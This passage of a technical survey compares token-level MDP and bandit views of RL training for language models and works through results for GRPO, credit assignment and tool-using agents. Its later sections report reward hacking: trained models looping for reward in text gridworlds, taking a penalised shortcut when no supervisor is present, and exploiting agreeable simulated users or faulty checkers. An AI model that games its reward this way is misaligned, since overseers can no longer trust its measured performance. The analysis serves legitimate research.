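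Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026) study the *tree MDP*, the closest match in name to the token tree, in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*. Their examples are card and board games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, which depend on the cards and the opponent. The paper treats each deterministic policy as one action of a bandit, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of states.

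Their algorithms make this practical by sharing data between policies. If a policy would make all the choices that lead to some final state, each game played with it helps estimate the probability of reaching that state, even if the game ends elsewhere. The algorithms can reuse this data for any other policy that makes those choices. The resulting regret bound grows with log T and sums one term per final state rather than one per policy.

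In a five-card version of Kuhn poker with 1,024 policies, their algorithm found a near-best policy after an average of 3.6 million games, compared with 7.9 million for an ordinary bandit algorithm. In the three-card version, which has only 64 policies, sharing didn't help, and their algorithm needed 2.2 million games while the bandit algorithm needed 0.5 million.

Text generation reverses this situation, because the transitions are known and the rewards may not be. The tokens a model chooses determine its response, so there are no transition probabilities to estimate. If the rewards were also known, the learner could compute the best response without any trials. If they are unknown, the learner must write a response to discover its score, and Shah and colleagues note that their data sharing would lose its advantage in that case. Sharing could then only merge policies that write the same response,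 which the contextual bandit does from the start.

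## Whether token-level training is a bandit method

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that many developers who describe their training as a token-level MDP are really solving a contextual bandit. They focus on GRPO, the algorithm that scores each sampled response against others to the same prompt. Their argument starts from two assumptions that DeepSeek made when it trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO:

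- The state is the list of tokens written so far, so it is just a record of the model's own actions.
- A checker gives the finished response 1 or 0, and the algorithm credits every token equally with the result.

They conclude that the tokens of a response are only parts of one large action. The environment does nothing between tokens, and no token gets credit for what it made possible. On this view, GRPO amounts to *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example responses that someone supplies. In the filtered, iterative version, the model writes the examples, a checker sorts them, and the process repeats with the updated model.

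The two assumptions are of different kinds. Text really does have histories as states, but equal credit is a choice made by GRPO's designers, and another algorithm could divide the credit differently in the same MDP. Equal credit can therefore show that GRPO is a bandit method, but not that the MDP is a bandit. The argument also runs together three claims:

- *The two descriptions allow the same response distributions.* This is true, because token probabilities and response probabilities determine each other.
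- *They give the same gradient.* This is true of the simplest training method, but not of most methods in use.
- *They pose the same learning problem.* This depends on what the learner can observe and do.

### From GRPO to supervised fine-tuning

GRPO gives each response an advantage A, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. For a response y of |y| tokens, it maximises

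(1 ÷ |y|) × Σ min(ρₜ A, clip(ρₜ) A) − β × (KL penalty),

where the sum runs over the tokens and ρₜ is the ratio of token t's new probability to its probability when the response was sampled. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, so the model gains nothing by moving a token's probability further in the rewarded direction.

Samineni and colleagues simplify this in four steps:

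1. They drop the KL penalty, citing findings that it has little effect on performance and that clipping already keeps the policy close to the previous one.
2. They assume that every ratio lies within the clipping range, so the minimum and the clipping disappear. They note that clipping can go back in later.
3. They move A outside the sum, because it is the same for every token.
4. They separate the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

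The remaining objective raises the log-probabilities of tokens in correct responses and lowers those in incorrect ones. GRPO's weights depend on the success rate p. With many samples, a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one has −√(p/(1 − p)), so correct responses get more weight when they are rare. The supervised version uses equal weights of 0.5. Both methods ignore groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong.

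However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no examples to avoid. A method that samples responses from the current model, then makes correct ones more likely and incorrect ones less likely, is a simple policy-gradient method with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The derivation shows a close resemblance between two bandit-style reinforcement learning methods, one of which is called "supervised".

The first step also matters more for reward hacking than for accuracy. The KL penalty is the only part of GRPO that uses the reference model. Clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, so over many updates a clipped policy can still move far from the reference model.

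### Results on GSM8K and Countdown

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each of two Qwen-2.5 models solved after training.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
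| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Supervised, correct and incorrect | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Supervised, correct only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Supervised, incorrect only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

Before training, the larger model solved 22.7% of GSM8K, and the other three starting scores were close to zero. The version that uses both kinds of response also came within about 1.3 points of GRPO on GSM8K with DeepSeek-Math 7B (83.7 against 82.4), Qwen3-8B (91.5 against 92.1) and Llama-3.2 3B (83.5 against 84.6).

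These results support the claim of "comparable" performance on GSM8K. On Countdown, the larger Qwen model scored 5.5 points lower with the supervised version than with GRPO, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce on a 1,000-problem test. Similar scores are also weaker evidence than a proof of equivalence, because different algorithms can reach the same accuracy.

Sampling from the current model during training seems to be important. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a counting task, either with GRPO or on correct responses sampled once from the untrained model. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on three sets of prompts. On the set where the gap was 10.9 points, drawing new samples from the improving model in three rounds closed 3.2 points of it. This doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose supervised method samples from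 the current model throughout. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, from still fresher samples or from GRPO's larger learning rate. The experiment did not separate these effects.

Samineni and colleagues also suggest that GRPO may only refine abilities the model already has. Chaudhry's results fit this suggestion. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98% of them, slightly more than the GRPO-trained models did. But the suggestion doesn't follow from the bandit description, because a bandit policy can be any distribution over responses, including one very different from the starting model's.

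### Why the plain gradient is the same

For a prompt x, the expected score is J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), summed over all responses. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

This is the bandit's policy gradient. A response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and

∇J = E[Σ R(x, y) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)],

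where the sum runs over the tokens and sₜ is the prefix before token t. This is the policy gradient of the token-level MDP, which multiplies each token's term by the rewards that follow it. When the only reward comes at the end, every token's multiplier is R. The two expressions are equal for each sampled response, not just on average. For this method, equal credit is exact.

We can also subtract any number b(sₜ) that depends only on the prefix without changing the expected gradient. The token probabilities at a prefix always add up to 1, so ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) averages to zero over the next token. If b(sₜ) is the expected score from the prefix sₜ, the subtraction gives the token-level advantages of a perfect critic.

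The current four-response model starts with *a* with probability 0.6, and the proxy gives 1 to aa and 2 to bb. Suppose a parameter z sets the log-odds of an opening *a*. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.4 for an opening *a* and −0.6 for an opening *b*. With whole-response scores, the expected gradient is

0.3 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 × (−0.6) = −0.24.

With token advantages of −0.4 for *a* and +0.6 for *b*, it is

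0.6 × (−0.4) × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.24.

Token-level credit gives the same direction on average as the whole-response score, but with less noise. A single sample's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.38 when we subtract the average score of 0.9 from the whole-response score, and 0.10 when we use the perfect critic. Token-level credit therefore needs about a fifteenth as many samples for the same precision.

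*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) extends the identity to rewards on individual tokens. If the response's score is the sum of its token rewards, discounted or not, the score alone gives an unbiased gradient. Rewards from before a token depend only on the prefix, so they average out just as b(sₜ) does. The paper concludes that GRPO can do token-level modelling. However, the identity covers only the plain gradient, which GRPO usually modifies by dividing by length and clipping.

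The identity helps explain the GSM8K and Countdown table. Rewarding correct responses with 1, penalising incorrect ones with −1, or doing half of each gives the same expected gradient, ∇p, because the three scores differ only by a constant. Discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect makes the gradients differ. With five samples per prompt, and ignoring length, training on correct responses gives (1 − p⁴)∇p, and training on incorrect ones gives (1 − (1 − p)⁴)∇p. When p is close to zero, the first is almost ∇p but the second is only about 4p∇p. This may partly explain why training on incorrect responses alone failed on Countdown, but it can't fully explain it, because the smaller model also started near zero on GSM8K and still learned.

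### Critics, clipping and length

PPO's critic is rarely perfect. PPO usually computes a token's advantage by adding up the changes in the critic's estimate from that token onwards, multiplying a change k steps later by λᵏ. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving R minus the estimate at the prefix, which is unbiased however poor the critic is. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors bias the gradient.

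Chen and colleagues found that PPO's critic comes close to giving every prefix the average score of that prompt's responses. If a critic did exactly that, its estimate would change only at the last token, and a token k places earlier would receive λᵏ times the response's advantage. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end would receive 0.6% of the advantage. In the four-response model, λ = 0 would leave the choice of the first token untrained. Chen and colleagues note that DeepSeek also got better results from PPO with λ = 1 than with 0.95.

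Clipping also depends on whether the action is a token or the whole response. PPO, as described in *Back to Basics* (2024), clips each token's ratio separately. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a correct two-token response has ratios of 1.5 and 0.7. Token-level clipping stops the update for the first token, but response-level clipping would stop nothing, because the ratio for the whole response is the product of the two, 1.05. If both ratios are 1.15, only response-level clipping stops the update, because the product is 1.32. According to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the algorithm GSPO keeps the response-level ratio but normalises it for length to make it more stable.

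If the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, all the ratios are 1 right after sampling, so Samineni and colleagues' assumption about clipping holds exactly for the first update on each batch. It becomes less accurate if training reuses the batch. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* found that a 30-billion-parameter model's training collapsed early without clipping when each batch was split into several updates.

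GRPO divides by the response length |y|, which changes the objective even on the first update. If we hold the advantages fixed, the expected update is the gradient of the average of A ÷ |y|, not of A. Subtracting a baseline then changes the expected gradient too, because the average of ∇log π(y | x) ÷ |y| is generally not zero. In the same tests, dividing by length left training stable but lowered the benchmark scores.

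### Why responses grow longer

Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth in response length during GRPO training to equal credit combined with this division by length. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, so the advantages are 1 and −1. An incorrect response is then weighted by −0.1 if it has 10 tokens and −0.01 if it has 100, so training favours the longer of two incorrect responses. Between two correct responses, it favours the shorter. Equal credit alone causes neither preference, because the plain gradient also credits every token equally and still follows the true expected score.

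In a test on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, correct responses grew slightly longer under GRPO, while incorrect ones first became shorter and then much longer. When the model was trained only on correct responses, both lengths stayed roughly constant. The timing fits the formula for the advantage, since the penalty on incorrect responses, √(p/(1 − p)), grows with the success rate p, and so does the incentive to lengthen them. But the remaining failures late in training probably come from harder problems, which may need longer answers anyway. The comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because the model trained only on correct responses also solved fewer problems.

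Responses also grow for reasons other than division by length. Chaudhry's version of GRPO averages over all the tokens in a batch instead of dividing by each response's length, and responses still grew. On a set of harder problems, the share of responses that reached the limit of 4,352 tokens rose from 13% to between 26% and 48%, depending on the training prompts. Accuracy on the main test rose too, so some of the extra length may have been useful reasoning.

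### Estimating the value of a prefix

A bandit learner that treats responses as unrelated actions learns nothing about *bb* from a sample of *ba*. But both responses start with *b*, and a learner that compares samples of them can find out whether that first token was good, even if the checker scores only complete responses.

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) uses this in an algorithm called TEMPO. TEMPO arranges the sampled responses to a prompt in a tree and values each prefix at the average score of the responses that begin with it. It then adds the change in value at each token to GRPO's usual signal. The value changes only where responses diverge, so all other tokens get the same credit as in GRPO.

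Suppose ten samples from the four-response model include aa, ab and bb three times each and ba once, exactly matching the model's probabilities. For the response ba, GRPO's signal before scaling is −0.9 for both tokens. TEMPO adds the perfect critic's advantages, 0.6 for the *b* and −1.5 for the *a*, giving −0.3 and −2.4. TEMPO still discourages the opening *b*, but much less than the mistaken *a* that follows.

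With exact prefix values, the added terms would have the same expected gradient as the plain method, so the total would be twice as large. The benefit is lower noise, with the standard deviation for the first token of the example falling from 1.6 to 0.9 times the average gradient. TEMPO can therefore improve on bandit-style training even though both follow the same direction on average.

Tran and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 91.0% on the MATH benchmark with TEMPO, compared with 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO. On medical questions, the figures were 79.2%, 76.1% and 72.0%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH they report a lead of 4.6 points over GRPO in their main results but leads of only about 0.5 to 2 points in their comparison of group sizes.

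The method can also place corrections only where the sampled responses diverge. They sampled six responses per question, and six responses can diverge at no more than five places. If a response diverges from the others at its third token and has an arithmetic error at its 400th, the correction falls on the third token. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes VinePPO, an alternative that takes more computation. It feeds a partial response back to the model and samples new continuations, so it can estimate the value of any prefix, including one just before the 400th token. This requires restarting a response in the middle, which the contextual bandit doesn't allow.

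Chen and colleagues instead share information between different prefixes. Their method, Numca, treats two partial solutions as the same state if they have reached the same numbers, even if the wording differs. On mathematical problems, its average error in prefix values was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for the group average, and in training it beat GRPO on five of six benchmarks. On science questions, where numbers are less informative, the error was no lower. Chen and colleagues give up the tree structure because most prefixes in a tree of long responses occur only once.

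### Acting on a random policy's values

He, Ye and colleagues use the tree differently in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). They consider a policy that chooses every token uniformly at random. The value of a token under this policy is the expected final score if the model writes that token and continues at random. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that always choosing the token with the highest such value is optimal if the process is deterministic, tree-structured and of limited length, and every final reward is either 0 or some fixed positive number.

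The proof depends only on whether each value is zero or positive, not on how large it is. If no continuation of a token earns the reward, the token's value is zero. If at least one does, choosing tokens at random produces it with some probability, so the value is positive. When a rewarded response exists, the highest-valued first token therefore leads to a prefix from which success is still possible. The same holds at every later prefix, so the last token earns the reward. The proof doesn't need a tree, because the same reasoning works in any deterministic process with a fixed number of steps, as long as the values take account of the steps remaining.

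The theorem fails with graded rewards because their sizes matter. Suppose the scores are 10 for *aa*, 0 for *ab*, and 6 for both *ba* and *bb*. If the model writes at random, an opening *a* is worth 5 on average and an opening *b* is worth 6. The greedy policy therefore chooses *b* and scores 6, although *aa* would have scored 10. Ordinary training repeats the evaluation as the policy improves. Once the model has learned to follow *a* with *a*, the value of an opening *a* rises to 10 and the choice changes to *a*. The theorem shows that pass/fail rewards make this repetition unnecessary.

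In the contextual bandit, the theorem is trivial and the counterexample no longer works. Each action is a complete response, so its value equals its score whatever the policy, and the greedy choice is the best response.

The theorem is also far from a practical method. A random continuation of a long prompt almost never produces a correct answer, so sampling couldn't distinguish most positive values from zero. He and colleagues' algorithm, ROVER, samples from the current language model instead. It represents a token's value by the change in its log-probability since the last round, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and assigns the result to every token in the response. Incorrect responses then have negative rewards, so the proof's distinction between zero and positive values no longer applies.

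ROVER also chooses tokens at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/temperature), to keep its answers varied. A theorem by He and colleagues gives a lower bound on this rule's success rate when it uses exact random-policy values. At the temperature of 1 that they use in practice, however, the bound guarantees almost nothing for a vocabulary of realistic size. If one token out of 128,000 leads to certain success and the rest to failure, the rule picks that token with probability 0.00002.

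Even so, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with ROVER averaged 48.4% over seven benchmarks, against 41.1% for the best competing method. With 256 attempts per problem on three mathematics competitions, its lead was 16.8 points. These results are evidence that ROVER works, but they don't test the theorem, because the algorithm departs from the theorem's assumptions in so many ways.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a response that the checker accepts. Suppose aa is the only correct response, but a faulty checker also accepts ba and bb. Under random writing, an opening *a* has a value of 0.5 and an opening *b* has a value of 1. The greedy policy therefore starts with *b*, and the checker accepts every response it writes, although none is correct. A policy that maximised the checker's score by another method might have chosen aa, which earns the same score. Under the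 random policy, openings with many accepted continuations have higher values, so acting greedily on those values can lead the model to the openings after which the checker makes the most mistakes.

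## Tool results, users and shortened contexts

In the token tree, the model writes every token after the prompt. An *agent* also reads text it did not write, such as search results, program output and users' replies. *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's task on two levels. At each turn, the model reads a text and writes a message, token by token. The environment then runs the message as a command and returns a reward and a new text.

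If the state is the whole *transcript* (everything the model and the environment have written so far), the process is still a tree, because only one sequence of events leads to each transcript. But the environment now determines some of the branches, possibly at random. A random prompt is already such a branch, and a tool result is like a new prompt in the middle of the episode.

Splitting messages into tokens can change the task, because a discount at every token favours shorter messages. Wen and colleagues show that the token-level and message-level versions agree if the discount within a message is 1, even when the discount between messages is below 1.

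### Strategies instead of responses

Suppose the model writes the first of two tokens and a tool writes the second. After an *a*, the tool returns *a* with probability 0.8 and *b* with probability 0.2. After a *b*, it always returns *a*. A model that writes *a* first with probability p produces *aa* with probability 0.8p, *ab* with probability 0.2p and *ba* with probability 1 − p. These distributions form a line segment inside the triangle of all distributions over the three transcripts. No policy always produces *aa*, so we can't treat transcripts as the actions of a bandit.

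We can still treat complete *strategies* as actions. A strategy fixes what the model will write after every possible tool result, and its reward is its average score. This bandit is correct but not very informative. With ten turns, two possible messages per turn and two possible tool results after each message but the last, there are 524,288 transcripts but about 10³⁰⁸ strategies. The bandit also doesn't represent the overlap between strategies that differ only after a rare error message. The card-game algorithms of Shah and colleagues exploit such overlaps, and they suit agents better than they suit plain text generation because the probabilities of a tool's results may be unknown.

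Theorem 1 on hackability assumes nothing about transitions, so it also covers agents. The short proof by mixing policies also works for agents if the model's input includes the whole transcript, because the transcript records the model's earlier choices. The results for fixed responses change more, because an agent's fixed strategy can still lead to several transcripts. One such result is that in plain text generation with one prompt and greedy decoding, a proxy that never reverses the order of two responses is unhackable.

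Suppose the true scores in the tool example are 10 for aa, 6 for ba and 0 for ab, and the proxy scores are 10, 9 and 0. Both rewards rank the transcripts in the same order. Greedy decoding makes the model deterministic, but the tool's replies are still random. The tool returns *a* after *a* 80% of the time, so always opening with *a* earns 8 on both rewards, while always opening with *b* earns a true return of 6 and a proxy return of 9. The two rewards disagree about which strategy is better whenever the tool returns *a* after *a* between 60% and 90% of the time. Above 90%, opening with *a* is better under both, so a more reliable tool would make the proxy safe without changing either reward.

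### Do the two kinds of penalty diverge?

Whether action and occupancy penalties diverge for agents, as *Correlated Proxies* predicts, depends on what counts as a state.

Take the full transcript first. Its probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The environment's factors are the same for the trained model and the reference model, so they cancel:

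P(transcript) ÷ P_ref(transcript) = Π π(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ π_ref(aₜ | hₜ),

where the product runs over the model's tokens aₜ, and hₜ is the transcript before each one. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained model's transcripts shows that the KL divergence between transcript distributions is still the sum of the expected divergences at the model's tokens. A developer can compute it without knowing how the tools work.

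The chi-squared divergence between transcript distributions depends on the same ratio, so the lower bound on true return in *Correlated Proxies* also holds for whole transcripts, but it may no longer be useful. With one prompt and no tools, a positive correlation ensures that some policy makes the bound positive, because the model can raise the probability of any high-scoring response. With tools, some of the variation in the proxy comes from chance in the tools' results, which no policy can control.

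The penalties differ when we measure occupancy over states of the world that many transcripts share, such as the contents of a booking database. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the KL divergence between outputs equals the divergence between the states they lead to, plus the average divergence among outputs that lead to the same state. Merging transcripts into shared states can therefore reduce the KL divergence but not increase it.

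For example, suppose an agent adjusts a setting 100 times, up or down by one unit, and the reference policy chooses at random. One new policy moves up with probability 0.6 at every step. Another moves up with probability 0.6 on odd steps and 0.4 on even steps. For each policy, the action divergence from the reference totals about 2.01. The first policy ends 20 units higher than the reference on average, and the divergence between their final settings is also about 2.01. The second ends where the reference does on average, and the divergence between their final settings is below 0.001. A penalty on actions is therefore the same for both policies, while a penalty on final settings restrains the first policy's drift and barely penalizes the second's harmless variation.

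The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* fit this account. In each of its four environments without a language model, the best occupancy penalty beat the best action penalty. In a gridworld, where an agent moves around a small grid of cells watering tomatoes, the reference policy had a true reward of 5.86. The chi-squared penalty raised it to 6.24 when applied to actions and 9.17 when applied to state-action occupancy. In the traffic simulator, however, a chi-squared penalty on states alone gave a lower true reward than the action penalty.

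*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found occupancy penalties less promising. It trained three gridworld policies: a safe starting policy, one that exploits the observed reward, and one trained on the true reward. It then scored each policy by its observed return minus a weighted occupancy divergence from the safe policy, and checked whether any weight ranked the third policy highest. With KL divergence and one type of policy, such a weight existed in all ten runs of one gridworld and in no run of three others. A better policy may have to depart from the safe policy as much as a hacking policy does, and then no weight ranks it above the hacking policy.

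Neither paper tested occupancy penalties on language-model agents. To do so, a developer would first have to choose what to include in the state. If the state includes only the final booking, an agent that lied to the customer can reach the same state as one that told the truth, and a penalty based on that state can't distinguish the two agents.

### When part of the transcript is missing

Long transcripts may not fit in a model's context, so developers cut or summarise them. Different histories can then produce the same context, so the contexts no longer form a tree, even though the full transcripts still do.

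Suppose a file is equally likely to be in folder *a* or folder *b*, and the agent has two attempts to find it. If its context shows nothing about the first attempt, an agent that always makes the same choice succeeds with probability 0.5, and one that picks a folder at random each time succeeds with probability 0.75. An agent that sees the full transcript can try each folder once and always succeed. When different histories leave the agent with the same context, the best policy may have to be random, which is never the case in an ordinary MDP.

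Like a model that can't see its own first token, this agent can't reproduce a mixture of "always open *a*" and "always open *b*", so the short proof of Theorem 1 fails. If the shortened context still contains everything that affects future results and rewards, it is a proper state, and the published theorem applies. Otherwise the problem is partially observable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves that case to future work and suggests replacing the hidden state with the agent's beliefs about it, but an agent that has lost part of its history may be unable to compute those beliefs.

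Hackability persists because the test that compares the gradients of the two returns still applies. The model in the earlier example, with returns of pq and p + q, had this kind of gap in its context.

### Gridworlds played in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides evidence from agents with shortened contexts. Çağatan and Zhao converted nine small gridworlds into text. The model sees a grid of characters and chooses to move up, down, left or right, for at most 50 steps. Some gridworlds have an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

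During training, the prompt showed the current grid, the step number and only the last two steps. Many histories therefore produced the same prompt, although the step number prevented a prompt from recurring within an episode. The world itself can still return to an earlier state. In Boat Race, the agent earns a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and it can collect this reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth over one tile. The exploit works even though the transcript grows each time, because the reward depends on the boat's position.

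Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the task. GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. These results are weak evidence of reward hacking because the prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

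The training experiments are more informative. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward. The table shows approximate results for the two largest models in two gridworlds. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always penalises it.

| Gridworld and model size | Hidden reward before | Hidden reward after | Observed reward after |
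|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −56 | 10 | 25 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | 25 | 40 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −23 | 0 | 22 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −29 | 0 | 22 |

Hidden reward rose substantially in all four of Çağatan and Zhao's rows because the untrained models did so badly, yet they conclude that training fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse. None of these results is reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a lower true return than the reference policy's. The rewards in Absent Supervisor are still a hackable pair under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, since taking the shortcut when nobody is watching earns more observed reward and less hidden reward than going around.

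Boat Race mainly illustrates a different problem, which is that the observed reward is nearly the same for looping and for completing laps. The trained models looped, earning about 22 in observed reward and about 0 in hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, earning about 24 in observed reward and 48 in hidden reward. Training settled on looping, the behaviour found first.

Showing the model ten past steps instead of two did not stop it from taking the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, so the short context was probably not the main cause. GiGPO, which compares different actions taken from the same state, did not help either. It can make these comparisons because gridworld states recur, but they can't reveal a safe route that no sampled episode takes. All the training runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which was insufficient, and none tested a stronger one.

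### When the simulator is wrong

Running every training episode with real users would be slow and expensive, so developers often simulate them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users for tasks such as persuasion, travel planning and tool use. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a language model to generate the tool results during reinforcement learning. A developer with the right reward can still train the wrong policy if the simulator responds differently from the real environment.

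*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this *model exploitation*. Two transition rules T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The definition has the same form as hackability, but the reward is fixed and the environment varies.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if the user confirms its answer. One policy guesses immediately, and another asks a question first. Real users confirm the guess 40% of the time and the answer given after a question 60% of the time. A simulated user that is too agreeable confirms them 90% and 80% of the time, respectively, so training in the simulator favours guessing.

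When the language model writes every token, it can't exploit a faulty simulator, because software can append each chosen token exactly. In the contextual bandit, the episode ends after one action, so no later state can affect the return.

Every exploitable pair of transition rules gives rise to a hackable pair of rewards. In the real environment, π is better under the original reward. If the second reward is the occupancy measure of π′ minus that of π, then π′ is better under it, because the difference in return is the squared length of that vector. The converse is false, since a reward that counts every *a* and one that counts every *b* are hackable, but neither return depends on the transitions, so no error in a simulator could reverse a ranking.

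If the policy set contains an open set, any two transition rules that rank the policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. For finite policy sets, the corrected Theorem 2 guarantees a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that transition rules have no such guarantee. Its counterexample has two situations, equally likely to start an episode, and three policies. One policy acts correctly in both situations, one in only the first, and one in neither. Under every transition rule, the policy that is correct in both situations does best and the one that is correct in neither does worst.

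The counterexample is harmless, although the paper presents it as bad news. Every simulator, however inaccurate, ranks the policies correctly. The example rules out a general theorem but doesn't show that exploitation is hard to avoid in finite sets.

### How long a simulation can be trusted

The paper's positive result allows small disagreements. Let rewards be between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two rules' predictions of the next state, which is the most by which they can differ on the probability of any event. Then no two policies can have their order reversed by more than ε under both rules if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

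H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) ÷ 2.

With an error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 1, this *safe horizon* is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to only 101 steps. With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, the worst-case reversal is almost 50, out of a maximum return of 100. As δ goes to zero, the safe horizon grows without limit, which agrees with the result for plain text generation.

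The problem is milder for agents that receive a single score at the end. If the score is between 0 and 1 and the environment replies n times, the simulated and real distributions over transcripts differ by at most nδ in total variation. A policy's return therefore differs by at most nδ between the simulator and reality, and the size of a reversal can't exceed nδ either. This bound grows linearly with the number of replies, whereas with a reward at every step the loss can grow quadratically.

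Both bounds give little information about simulated users if the state is the exact transcript. A simulated user and a real one may express the same request in different words, which puts δ close to 1. The safe horizon is then barely more than 1 + ε. Grouping replies by meaning could reduce δ, but only if the agent and the reward also treat replies with the same meaning alike.

### Training with simulated users

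*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and combined several aspects of behaviour and feedback into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7. The score doesn't measure how often a simulator would rank two agents incorrectly.

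*LOGIGEN* (2026) gives more direct evidence of exploitation. It trained agents with one language model as the simulated user and tested them with another, GPT-4.1. When the training simulator ran at a temperature of 0.1, the training reward kept rising, but performance with GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made the simulated user more varied and reduced the problem. The fall shows that the agents had adapted too closely to one simulated user, but it doesn't measure performance with people, because GPT-4.1 is also a simulator.

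*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) identifies one flaw that training can exploit, which is that simulated users agree with the agent's mistakes, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found a similar problem in planning. When a language model also had to predict what other participants would do, plans looked better in its simulation than in reality, and the agent chose actions that the simulation overrated. Yet in the same paper, a policy trained to imitate 1,000 simulated games was nearly as good as one trained to imitate 1,000 real games. Simulated experience may be less risky for imitation than for optimisation, which favours actions that the simulator overrates.

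A better simulator would not fix a faulty reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in conversations with a simulated user, with the average of a reward model's scores for its replies as the reward. Each reply became part of the context for the next score, so the reward model could penalise repeated tricks. The model still learned some of the same exploits as in single-response training, including asking several questions at once and presenting questions as lists of options.
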